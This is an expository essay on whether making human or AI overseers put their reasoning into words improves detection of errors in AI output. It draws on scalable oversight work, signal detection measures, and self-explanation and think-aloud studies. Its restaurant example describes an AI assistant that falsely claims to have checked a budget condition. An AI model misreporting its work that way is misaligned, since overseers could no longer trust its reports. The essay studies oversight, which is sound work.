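# Does Requiring Overseers to Articulate Their Reasoning Improve Detection of Model Errors?

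## What does it mean to make an overseer articulate, and how is the effect measured?

An overseer is a person or an AI model that judges whether an AI model's output is acceptable. Both kinds miss errors, and one proposed remedy is to make the overseer articulate its reasoning, which means putting it into words, spoken or written, before, during or after it decides. Teachers have long asked pupils to show their working, and courts have long expected judges to give written reasons. Whether articulation helps an overseer find errors has to be tested, and the result depends on two things that are easy to confuse: how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work, and how readily it rejects work of any kind.

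Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for the best French restaurant in Nashville that suits a modest budget and has good food and good service. The assistant recommends Chateau West and gives a numbered account of its work, in which it says it rechecked the evidence on price and confirmed that the restaurant meets the budget. A reviewer has to accept or reject this answer using a list of four candidate restaurants and seven excerpts from customer reviews. Chateau West is in the third of four price tiers, while the other three candidates are in the second, and one excerpt complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two". The recommendation therefore fails the budget condition, and the assistant's claim to have checked it is false. Le Sel, one of the cheaper candidates, would have been a correct answer, and the assistant would have presented it with an account in the same style.

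In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 19 test items of this kind from real reviews. Each item has a correct version and a version with a planted error, a known flaw used to measure detection. The flaw is easy to detect by the standards of real oversight, because the reviewer always has the evidence against the recommendation in front of them. With a code change that breaks only under heavy load, a reviewer faces the same choice with much less evidence.

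### Who checks AI output now

Software is the clearest example. AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies' own figures, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Models increasingly check that code too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer, a version of Claude, that reads proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. People still make the final decision, at least formally. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton calls Claude the primary creator and reviewer of code but leaves final approval to human engineers.

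People are deliberately spending less time on review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now aims for the least human review time that does not raise the number of reverted changes or incidents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a setting in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action, letting safe actions through and blocking risky ones.

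Other organizations seem to be moving the same way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures warrant some caution.

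Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A typical overseer might be a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways in which such oversight can be effective. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, the person spots inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides bad output and leaves good output alone, ideally so that person and system together do better than either would separately. Advocates of articulation usually have error detection in mind, but synergy is the fairer test because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error while also rejecting all the good output.

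Much of the research interest comes from *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let a weaker overseer reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, which Bodkin and colleagues trace to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. The older definition is about a shortage of attention, as when an expert has hundreds of code changes to read before the evening, while the newer one is about a shortage of ability, as when a novice has to judge an advanced proof. Articulation uses up attention, and it is not obvious how it could supply knowledge the overseer lacks, so it is at best a partial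 answer to either shortage.

Requiring a reviewer to write down its reasons is simpler than the better-known proposals in the field, and an organization could add this rule to the reviews it already runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists proposals such as giving weaker overseers more computing power and having capable models debate each other. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier lab uses such protocols in production. The Singapore Consensus also identifies a core gap, that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI overseers themselves.

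### Kinds of articulation

Researchers have studied articulation under several names, which refer to activities that demand different things of the overseer. Two of these, thinking aloud and self-explanation, don't need an audience. Thinking aloud means saying one's thoughts as they occur, without having to explain them. A reviewer of the Nashville answer might say "tier three, the others are tier two" and move on. Self-explanation takes more work because the reviewer explains the material to itself to understand it, and so has to say why a restaurant in the third price tier would suit a modest budget.

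To justify a decision, an overseer states reasons for it that someone else may read or question. The "comprehension audits" that Bodkin and colleagues propose are similar. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance, and development of that piece would stop if they could not. The auditors would grade the team's understanding of the work, which is broader than an overseer's reasons for any single decision to accept or reject.

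Structured forms and checklists specify in advance what the reviewer must address. For the restaurant answer, a form might have one line each for budget, food and service, and ask the reviewer to enter the excerpt that supports each. The design matters because a reviewer can tick a box next to "budget" without thinking, but has to read the excerpts to find one that supports Chateau West's prices. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work. Because it covers only faults, a reviewer who has to write one looks for them, and may well find some in the correct answer too.

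Two further choices apply to all of these, and the first is timing. Having to give reasons can change the verdict if the overseer writes them first, if it can revise the verdict afterward, or if it knew beforehand that it would have to give reasons and so read more carefully. Otherwise, the reasons can only justify a verdict already reached. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what precedes it, so a model that outputs "reject" and then a reason has not used that written reason to reach the verdict. It may still have reasoned at length before its visible answer, in which case asking for an explanation adds less than it appears to. When the overseer gives the verdict and reasons in one response, the experimenter therefore has to record which came first.

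The other choice is whether an organization asks for reasons with every decision, only when the overseer accepts an output, or only when the overseer overrides the AI. Because writing takes effort, requiring reasons for only one kind of decision makes the other easier. That could change how often overseers reject outputs without changing how well they judge them.

It also matters whether the overseer writes the reasons or reads someone else's, and many experiments combine the two. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the overseer is a language model that states a reason with its verdict, and the experimenters vary the account it reads, which purports to come from the model under review. This design can show how reading an account affects an overseer, but not how stating a reason does, because the overseer states one in every condition. The same caution applies when a person reads a critique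 written by an AI model, since that person has not necessarily articulated any reasons.

### Catching more errors and judging better

An overseer can err by accepting a flawed output or by rejecting a sound one, so measuring its accuracy requires two rates. The catch rate, or hit rate, is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer rejects or flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it rejects or flags. An experiment with only flawed outputs can measure only the catch rate, and an overseer that rejects everything will score 100% on it.

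Signal detection theory converts the two rates into separate measures of ability and caution. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the reasoning and the arithmetic in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each output gives the overseer some impression that it is flawed. This impression is stronger on average for flawed outputs, but some sound outputs look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The overseer rejects an output when the impression passes a threshold. If the overseer lowers the threshold, it catches more flawed outputs but also rejects more sound ones. To catch more flawed outputs while rejecting fewer sound ones, it has to get better at telling them apart.

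Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the overseer sees the difference. The criterion, written c, measures where it puts the threshold. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

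A d' of 0 means that the overseer rejects flawed and sound work equally often, and larger values mean that it distinguishes them better. A c of 0 means that the overseer has no bias toward accepting or rejecting, a positive c means that it tends to accept, and a negative c means that it tends to reject. Some papers omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meanings of positive and negative values. The word "sensitivity" can also mislead, because in medicine and machine learning it often means the catch rate alone.

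A hypothetical reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of which are flawed. Without writing reasons, the reviewer catches 12 of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 sound ones. When required to write reasons, the same reviewer catches 15 and wrongly rejects 20.

| | Without articulation | With articulation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 80 | 8 | 20 |
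| Catch rate, H | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.67 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 84 | 75 |

The catch rate rose from 60% to 75% under the rule because the reviewer's threshold for flagging outputs fell. Discrimination also fell slightly, so the catch rate alone would make the rule look more successful than it was. A reviewer who kept the original d' of 1.53 and lowered the threshold could have caught the same 15 flawed outputs with about 16 false alarms instead of 20.

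The 0.18 fall in d' could easily be chance, because with only 20 flawed outputs the standard error of each d' is about 0.34. Stanislaw and Todorov also explain that d' is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from flawed and from sound work both follow bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change of threshold alone will move d', and testing for this takes graded ratings rather than accept-or-reject verdicts. For both reasons, a small change in d' next to a large change in c is weak evidence about ability in either direction.

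The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This often happens when planted errors are few or obvious. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the count of hits and the count of false alarms, and 1 to both the count of flawed outputs and the count of sound ones, before calculating the rates.

The distinction affects which remedies work. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty. Remedies that suit that cause would fail if the inspectors were becoming less able to see faults.

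False alarms become a much larger burden when flaws are rare. In the example, 12 of the silent reviewer's 20 rejections are correct, so its precision, the share of rejections that are right, is 60%. With articulation, 15 of 35 are correct, or 43%. If only 1% of outputs were flawed and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, 10,000 outputs would include 100 flawed ones. The silent reviewer would catch 60 of them and wrongly reject 990 sound outputs, so its precision would be just under 6%. The articulating reviewer would catch 75 and wrongly reject 2,475, which lowers precision to about 3%. Experimenters usually plant errors at a much higher rate than they occur in real work, so precision measured in an experiment will overstate the overseer's precision in practice.

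Whether the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the original 100 outputs, articulation produced 3 more catches and 12 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed flaw is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. At a flaw rate of 1%, the same change produces 15 more catches and 1,485 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than 99 times as harmful. A missed error in a restaurant tip is nowhere near that harmful, but one in a change to the software that controls a power plant may be.

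An overseer can also catch an error by accident. A reviewer might reject Chateau West because of a complaint about the service and never notice the price. Chen and colleagues therefore record whether the reviewer names the condition that the restaurant actually violates, which they call a right-reason hit. This check requires a stated reason, so articulation is useful to the experimenter whether or not it helps the overseer.

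### Why articulation might work

Any effect could have several explanations, all of which are still hypotheses. One is that people who have to write spend longer on the task, and the extra time could raise d' whatever they write. An experimenter can test this by giving a silent group the same amount of time. A related possibility is that writing makes overseers read more closely. To quote the excerpt that supports a claim, an overseer has to find it, and may come across one that contradicts the claim while looking. Closer reading should help with flaws that are visible in the material and do little for flaws that only outside knowledge would expose.

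Articulation might also reveal gaps in the overseer's understanding. An overseer that feels sure an answer is right may find that it cannot explain why. This helps it tell flawed work from sound work only if such gaps appear more often with flawed work. A difficult but correct proof could also expose a gap, and an overseer that rejects whatever it cannot explain would then raise more false alarms.

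An overseer who fears scrutiny may check more carefully, or may pick whichever verdict is easier to defend. In an organization that punishes missed errors and forgives delays, the easier verdict to defend is rejection.

Finally, requiring reasons may only lower the overseer's threshold for rejecting an output. The overseer might take the requirement as a hint that something is wrong, or find it hard to accept an output after writing down doubts about it. In that case, c would fall, d' would not change, and telling overseers to reject more readily would have the same effect without any writing.

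## Does explaining material to oneself improve understanding?

An overseer who understands an output better should find its errors more easily, and psychologists have tested for nearly four decades whether self-explanation improves understanding. Their findings are fairly encouraging for learning, but they apply only partly to oversight, because most participants were students and the material they explained was usually correct.

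### How psychologists found the effect

*Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) followed eight students with no college physics as they learned mechanics from a textbook over several weeks. After answering questions on Newton's laws, each student talked aloud while studying three worked examples (problems with the solution written out line by line). The students then tried 12 problems modeled on the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter.

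The researchers split the group in half by score. The four better solvers averaged 82% and the four weaker ones 46%. While reading, the better solvers produced about 16 explanations of the physics per example, compared with about 4 for the weaker ones. One better solver, reading that a body stays at rest under three forces, remarked that the forces must cancel out. Both groups had recalled the same amount of Newton's laws before they started on the examples, so the better solvers had no obvious head start.

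The better solvers also said more often that they did not understand something, making 9.3 such remarks per example against the weaker solvers' 1.1. One example treats the knot where three strings meet as "the body" without explanation. Three of the four better solvers, but none of the weaker ones, said they did not follow this step. A reviewer needs the same habit of stopping at a step that doesn't obviously follow, but in the textbook the step was sound and the reader lacked the knowledge to follow it.

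The study had only eight students and grouped them by outcome, and the better solvers also spent nearly twice as long on each example, so it cannot show that explaining caused the better scores. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues therefore had fourteen eighth-grade pupils read a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system and prompted them to explain each sentence after reading it. Ten others read the passage twice with no prompts.

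Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the unprompted group between a test before the reading and one after it. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions asked why a hole in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, would make the body distribute oxygen less efficiently. The passage never states what the septum is for, so pupils had to work it out. Eight of the 14 prompted pupils ended with a fully correct picture of how blood circulates, as did two of the nine unprompted pupils who had not started with one.

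This is better evidence of causation, but it has two weaknesses. The unprompted pupils read the text twice to make study time roughly equal, yet they took 1 hour 6 minutes on average, while the prompted pupils took 2 hours 5 minutes. The experimenters also stopped the prompted pupils at 22 points to ask what a particular part was for, and many of the harder test questions depended on knowing that. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time and the experimenters' good questions.

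### Filling gaps and noticing conflicts

Chi and colleagues proposed two ways in which explaining could produce understanding. One is that it makes readers infer what a text leaves out. The passage gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it described. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and then that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. While explaining these sentences, the pupil concluded that the septum works like a wall that keeps the blood from mixing. Neither sentence states this, but a pupil who has inferred it can answer the question about the hole. About 41% of the pupils' explanations connected a sentence to an earlier one, and another 30% connected a sentence to common sense or background knowledge.

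Explaining can also expose a conflict between the text and what the reader already believes. One pupil first believed that blood goes from the heart to the lungs and straight on to the body. When he read that blood returns from the lungs to the heart, he explained that it "has to go back to the heart" first, and so corrected his model. The researchers think explaining one sentence at a time helped because it kept each conflict small and easy to fix. They contrast him with a student who had read about blood clots. This student gave the textbook account of platelets forming a scab when asked how a cut heals, but when asked for his own theory, he said that the heart stops sending blood to the cut vessel. He could recite the two accounts separately without noticing that they disagreed.

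Both mechanisms are less dependable when the material may be wrong. About a quarter of the self-explanations in the physics and biology studies were incorrect, but this did not measurably harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that later sentences in the text exposed the mistakes, "because they always present correct information". AI output can be wrong, so a reviewer who notices that it conflicts with their beliefs cannot tell from the conflict alone which is at fault.

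Filling gaps could even conceal a flaw. A reader who fills in a missing step may supply a good reason that the output never contained, and then accept the output because of it. For example, a reviewer trying to explain why Chateau West suits a modest budget might fluently reason that the third of four price tiers is at least not the most expensive, and so reach the wrong verdict.

### How large is the effect?

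*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. It covers 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports, with 5,917 participants. Each study compared learners who were prompted or instructed to explain with learners who were not. The team excluded studies that combined self-explanation with feedback or summarizing, and studies in which experimenters only reminded people to keep talking.

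The pooled effect was g = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 means that the average learner prompted to self-explain did better than about 71% of unprompted learners, and that a randomly chosen prompted learner would beat a randomly chosen unprompted one about 65% of the time. The effect is respectable for an intervention that takes little effort, though the two groups' scores still overlap heavily.

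Both g and d' are distances in standard deviations, but g measures the distance between two groups' average test scores, while d' measures how far apart flawed and sound work look to one person. A g of 0.55 therefore can't be read as a gain of 0.55 in an overseer's sensitivity.

The effect also depended on what the comparison group did. It was 0.67 against learners who had no extra explanation (41 studies), 0.35 against learners who read an explanation written by someone else (6 studies), and 0.30 against learners who used another study technique (7 studies). The advantage over reading an explanation is uncertain. Lewandowsky's *Generating the angular velocities of planetary and annular gears* describes a review by Rittle-Johnson and Loehr that found mixed results and, on balance, no advantage for either method. If so, giving a reviewer a good explanation to read might improve understanding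 as much as making the reviewer write one, though the difficulty in oversight is finding an explanation that the reviewer can trust.

Bisra also sorted the studies by what participants were prompted to do. Several of the categories resemble what an organization might ask of a reviewer.

| What the prompt asked for | g | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a named concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
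| Justify one's own choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justify someone else's choice or decision | 0.43 | 8 |
| Explain one's own planning or performance (metacognitive) | 0.19 | 3 |

Requiring reviewers to give reasons for their verdicts belongs in the third row, and requiring them to explain why the AI acted as it did belongs in the fourth. Both kinds of prompt helped, but by about half as much as prompts about concepts. I would not rely much on the ranking, because studies that used different prompts also differed in their tasks and participants. Apart from a difference involving a single outlying study, only the difference between conceptual and metacognitive prompts held up in the follow-up tests. The metacognitive estimate is based on three studies and is compatible with no effect.

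It was less clear whether the format of the prompt mattered. Questions had a g of 0.56 across 36 studies, and direct instructions to explain had a g of 0.40 across 12. Fill-in-the-blank explanations had a g of 0.90 and multiple-choice explanations 0.24, but with only two studies each. Follow-up tests found no reliable difference between any two formats. It was also unclear whether it mattered if the prompts came during the task (57 studies) or after it (8 studies).

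Bisra then ran an experiment with 126 people recruited online, comparing general prompts to explain a passage with prompts that named its specific content. The general prompts led to better short answers than either the specific prompts or no prompts, but made no difference to free recall. This is slight evidence against the idea that a form must spell out every point for the reviewer to address, at least when the aim is comprehension.

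Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017) found smaller gains when they pooled experiments on mathematics alone. On tests given straight after the lesson, self-explanation prompts improved knowledge of procedures by 0.28 standard deviations, knowledge of concepts by 0.33, and transfer, the ability to adapt a procedure to an unfamiliar problem, by 0.46. Only nine experiments tested people again after a week to a month. By then the gain in transfer was 0.32, and the gains in procedures and concepts were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only seven experiments took place in classrooms, and their results were too weak to be conclusive. Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) also found that statistics students learned material better by explaining it but did not retain it better.

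Prompts to explain improved understanding of concepts more when experimenters trained people beforehand or gave them a structured way to respond, such as a partly written explanation to complete. About half of the mathematics experiments provided such support. An organization that only adds an empty "reasons" box to its review form provides neither, so it is using the less effective kind of prompt.

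### Time, knowledge and whose idea it is

Writing an explanation takes time that a learner could spend on something else. In *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) tested whether that time is well spent, using children learning to solve equations such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children write 15 or 20 in the blank because they take the equal sign to mean "add everything up". One group explained why a correct answer was right and a common wrong answer was wrong. A second group solved the same number of problems without explaining, and a third solved extra problems in the time the first group spent explaining. The first group learned more than the second, but its advantage over the third was modest and appeared on only some of the measures.

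The meta-analyses don't settle how much of the benefit comes from spending extra time. Of the 69 comparisons that Bisra collected, 47 had no usable report of whether the groups took equally long. The effect size (g) was 0.72 in the 16 studies where the explainers took longer and 0.41 in the 5 where the times were equal, but this difference could be due to chance. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found no reliable evidence that controlling for time reduced the effect in mathematics. Extra time therefore probably accounts for some of the benefit, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't account for all of it.

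The benefit of prompts to explain depends on what the learner already knows. People with little background often gain the most, but those who know too little to produce a relevant explanation tend not to benefit. Instruction can also make the prompts redundant. When Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) first taught children what the equal sign means, prompting them to explain their solutions added no benefit. Prompts may also be redundant for an expert reviewer, who may already silently make most of the inferences that prompts would elicit.

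The results are more worrying when people explain their own ideas. Kuhn and Katz (2009) had middle-school students predict the outcomes of a scientific task, and asked some of them to explain why each factor would or would not make a difference. The predictions were often wrong. Students who explained their predictions were later worse at basing claims on evidence than students who only predicted, perhaps because explaining fixed their attention on the theory they already held. Siegler (1995) found that five-year-olds who explained correct solutions later solved more new problems than those who explained their own solutions. The latter group did no better than children who explained nothing.

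An overseer who writes down the reasons for a first impression is explaining their own idea before knowing whether it is right. Self-explanation research offers the least support for this kind of explanation. Explaining the material before reaching a verdict would be closer to the conditions under which students benefited.

### Explaining past the exception

Explaining changes what people attend to as well as how hard they work. In 2010, Williams and Lombrozo had adults learn to categorize items by either explaining why each item belonged in its category or describing the item. Those who explained were better at categorizing new items but worse at remembering the details of the old ones. Legare and Lombrozo (2014) found the same tradeoff in preschool children, who understood a causal mechanism better after explaining it but recalled less about details such as the objects' colors. Explaining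 seems to make people look for a general pattern that covers the cases they are given and pay less attention to details that don't fit into it.

Explaining material to oneself can impair learning when a pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) gave college students categories in which a rule held for most members but not all. Some students explained why each example belonged to its category, while others thought aloud or prepared to explain later. The explainers had more trouble learning to classify the exceptions and were more likely to leave them out when describing the categories. They also applied the rule to new cases even when the features of those cases suggested a different category. The researchers found this in one experiment on artifacts and in another on the characteristics of people who behave in a certain way. A difference in effort does not easily explain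 the result, since greater effort should have helped with the exceptions too.

Many flaws in AI output are exceptions of this kind. Suppose a model makes the same edit to 20 files. The edit is right in 19 of them but introduces a bug in the twentieth, which handles missing values differently. A reviewer who has to explain why the change is correct will probably describe the pattern, which is correct, and may then look less closely at the one file that departs from it. If so, articulation would lower the catch rate for this sort of flaw with no compensating fall in false alarms, which in signal detection terms means a lower d'.

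By contrast, explaining ought to help if the edit rests on a mistaken idea of what the function does, because finding that kind of error requires looking for the general rule. Whether articulation improves detection may therefore depend on the kind of error, and an experiment that plants only one kind could easily mislead. The analogy is limited because the students in these experiments were asked to learn categories, not to look for mistakes, and the exceptions were genuine members of those categories.

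A reviewer could guard against the problem by explaining each file separately or by answering a question about what makes each one different. Either task would require attention to detail, which a general request for an explanation tends to reduce.

### When the explanation fails

Trying to explain something can be useful even when the explanation fails, because it can show people that they understand less than they thought. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, and the ratings dropped. Most people know what a zipper looks like and what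 it does, and they mistake this for knowledge of how the teeth lock together.

The illusion was strongest for things with working parts and hidden causes. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, and people were fairly accurate about whether they could describe a procedure or the plot of a film. Software, proofs and scientific arguments seem more like things with working parts and hidden causes than like simple facts, so reviewers of AI output may well be prone to the illusion.

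Expecting to explain something may not be enough to dispel the illusion of understanding it. Fukaya (2013) found that people judged their own comprehension more accurately after generating explanations, but not when they were only told to expect to explain. For an organization, this favors having reviewers write an explanation over warning them that someone might ask for one.

A reviewer's failure to explain a piece of code does not by itself show that the code is flawed. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less confident in their understanding of devices that work well when they tried to explain them. A reviewer who cannot explain the code may find out whether it is at fault by rereading it or asking a colleague.

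### Learning later and catching an error now

This research differs from oversight most in what the experimenters measured. They had people study something and then tested what they knew or could do. Bisra grouped the outcomes under headings such as recall, comprehension, inference, problem solving and transfer, with no heading for detecting errors. A reviewer has to judge the item at hand, and a student who will do better on a later test has not necessarily noticed a mistake in the material being studied.

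Experiments with incorrect worked examples are closer to an overseer's task. Siegler and Chen (2008) had children predict and then observe what happens when objects go into water. Children who explained both why the right outcome occurred and why a common wrong prediction was wrong did better on new problems than children who explained only the right outcome. Große and Renkl (2007) found that learners needed a fair amount of prior knowledge to benefit from incorrect solutions to probability problems.

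*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, however, found larger gains in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that included incorrect ones. Gains were also smaller in studies that added self-explanation prompts to the examples. The studies may have differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't directly contradict Siegler and Chen, but they make it hard to claim that explaining mistakes reliably helps people learn.

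Even this work mainly measured how well people solved later problems. The children in Siegler and Chen's experiment already knew which prediction was wrong when they explained it, but a reviewer has to find that out. To measure detection, the experimenters would have had to mix sound and flawed solutions without labels and ask whether each was sound.

Better learning could still help someone who reviews the same system repeatedly, though not someone who sees each system only once. Explaining one code change might give the reviewer a more accurate understanding of the software, which would make it easier to spot a flaw in a later change. An experiment that scores only the verdict on the item just explained would miss that benefit.

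## Does thinking aloud change performance?

Thinking aloud is less demanding than self-explanation. This makes it attractive to organizations, because reviewers could start narrating with very little training and a recording would show what they looked at.

Most of the research comes from psychologists who use thinking aloud to study how people solve problems. They call a method *reactive* if using it changes the thinking or performance it is meant to record, and they treat this as a flaw. Someone who supervises reviewers wants thinking aloud to change performance, because reviewers won't catch more errors if their accuracy stays the same.

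### Ericsson and Simon's three levels

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sorts verbal reports by how much work a speaker must do to report a thought. At Level 1 the thought is already in words, as when someone doing mental arithmetic says the intermediate results. At Level 2 the thought is an image or an abstract idea, and the speaker has to translate it into words. At Level 3 the speaker has to do something the task did not require, such as picking out thoughts of one kind or working out the reasons for an action.

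The theory's predictions depend on short-term memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is attending to at any moment. Saying aloud what is already there adds no information, so the next thought should be the same as it would have been in silence. Putting an image into words may slow the person down but should not change the order of thoughts. Asking for reasons brings new information into attention, which may change the thoughts that follow. Accuracy should therefore stay the same at Levels 1 and 2 but may change at Level 3.

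In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon argued that the change at Level 3 is usually an improvement. People who have to explain themselves tend to adopt more orderly and rigorous strategies, because those are easier to describe to someone else.

An ordinary instruction can ask for more than narration. Ericsson and Simon give the example of a driver who has to report every traffic hazard. This is Level 3 because the driver must keep checking whether each thought concerns a hazard. A reviewer who has to mention anything that looks wrong must do the same kind of checking. People also start explaining out of habit, so Ericsson and Simon recommend a warm-up task, such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. Fragments like "carry the 2" are a sign that the person is narrating rather than explaining.

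### The pooled evidence

*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was r = −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With groups of equal size, the average person thinking aloud would outperform about 48% of the silent group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The result held after controlling for whether the tasks were mainly visual.

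People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who stayed silent, but the size of the gain is less certain. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) report in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance across the 27 studies of explanation, which had 875 participants. That would imply a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations, twice the pooled effect of self-explanation on learning. They may have misread a correlation of 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation and imply a more plausible gain of half a standard deviation.

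The gains Ericsson and Simon describe were in comprehension and problem solving, as with the pupils who explained a text on the circulatory system. Explaining can also hurt performance when time is short. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe an experiment by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei (2000) in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who worked silently. Those who only thought aloud scored in between and did not differ reliably from either group.

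Every kind of talking tended to make people slower. People who thought aloud were no more accurate on average despite the extra time, which bears on the idea that articulation works simply by making overseers spend longer on the task. But the extra time probably went into speaking, so this is weak evidence about what a silent reviewer could do with a few more minutes for checking.

### Experiments that found an effect

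An average near zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989), Russo, Johnson and Stephens looked for such differences by giving 24 students four kinds of problem. In one, students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory. In another, they chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The others were anagrams and Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the figure that completes a visual pattern.

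| Task | Accuracy predicted from the theory | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Unchanged | No reliable change | +44% |
| Gambles | Unchanged | +20 percentage points | +22% |
| Mental addition | At risk | −14 percentage points | +7% |
| Raven's matrices | At risk | No reliable change | +7% |

The theory correctly predicted the result for addition, where talking competes with keeping a partial sum in mind. It was wrong about the gambles, and it predicted an effect on Raven's matrices that did not appear. But each accuracy figure came from only six students, so a few unusually able or careless ones could have shifted a result.

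Russo and colleagues speculate that students took fewer shortcuts with the tedious multiplication in the gambles because an experimenter would hear their mistakes. Another of their results fits this explanation. Accuracy also changed, mostly in the same direction, when students solved the problems silently and reported their thoughts only afterward. Because these students had already answered before they spoke, the change may have come from knowing they would have to report. If the improvement on gambles came from being answerable to someone, a reviewer narrating alone to a recorder that nobody plays back might not show it.

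*Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013) found that thinking aloud made people less accurate. Sixty psychology students were asked to interpret six line graphs. Students who studied each graph silently and then explained it gave more correct interpretations than students who thought aloud throughout. When all 60 students were ranked from fewest to most correct interpretations, the silent group's average rank was 40.8 and the think-aloud group's was 24.6.

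Ali and Peebles used two more groups to test other explanations. Students who thought aloud with no experimenter in the room had an average rank of 27.0, and those who thought aloud and then gave a summary averaged 29.6. Neither being watched nor lacking the chance to sum up seems to account for the difference. The result is a serious problem for the theory, because the students had the graph in front of them and the experimenters asked only for thoughts, not reasons. Ali and Peebles call it definitive, which is too strong for one experiment with 15 students in each group. They had found earlier that written interpretations were more accurate and detailed than spoken ones, but could not tell whether writing had helped or speaking had hurt.

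The effect of thinking aloud may also depend on age. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) had 30 younger and 31 older adults take Raven's matrices. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), older adults who thought aloud scored the equivalent of 11 IQ points higher on average, while younger adults did not benefit. Thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that it helped older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

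### Do the exceptions count against the theory?

Ericsson and Simon had warned about tasks that fill short-term memory, so the fall in addition scores supports their account. They also object, fairly, that many supposed counterexamples come from experiments that asked people for reasons. But that objection doesn't apply to the gamble and graph experiments, whose instructions followed Ericsson and Simon's rules.

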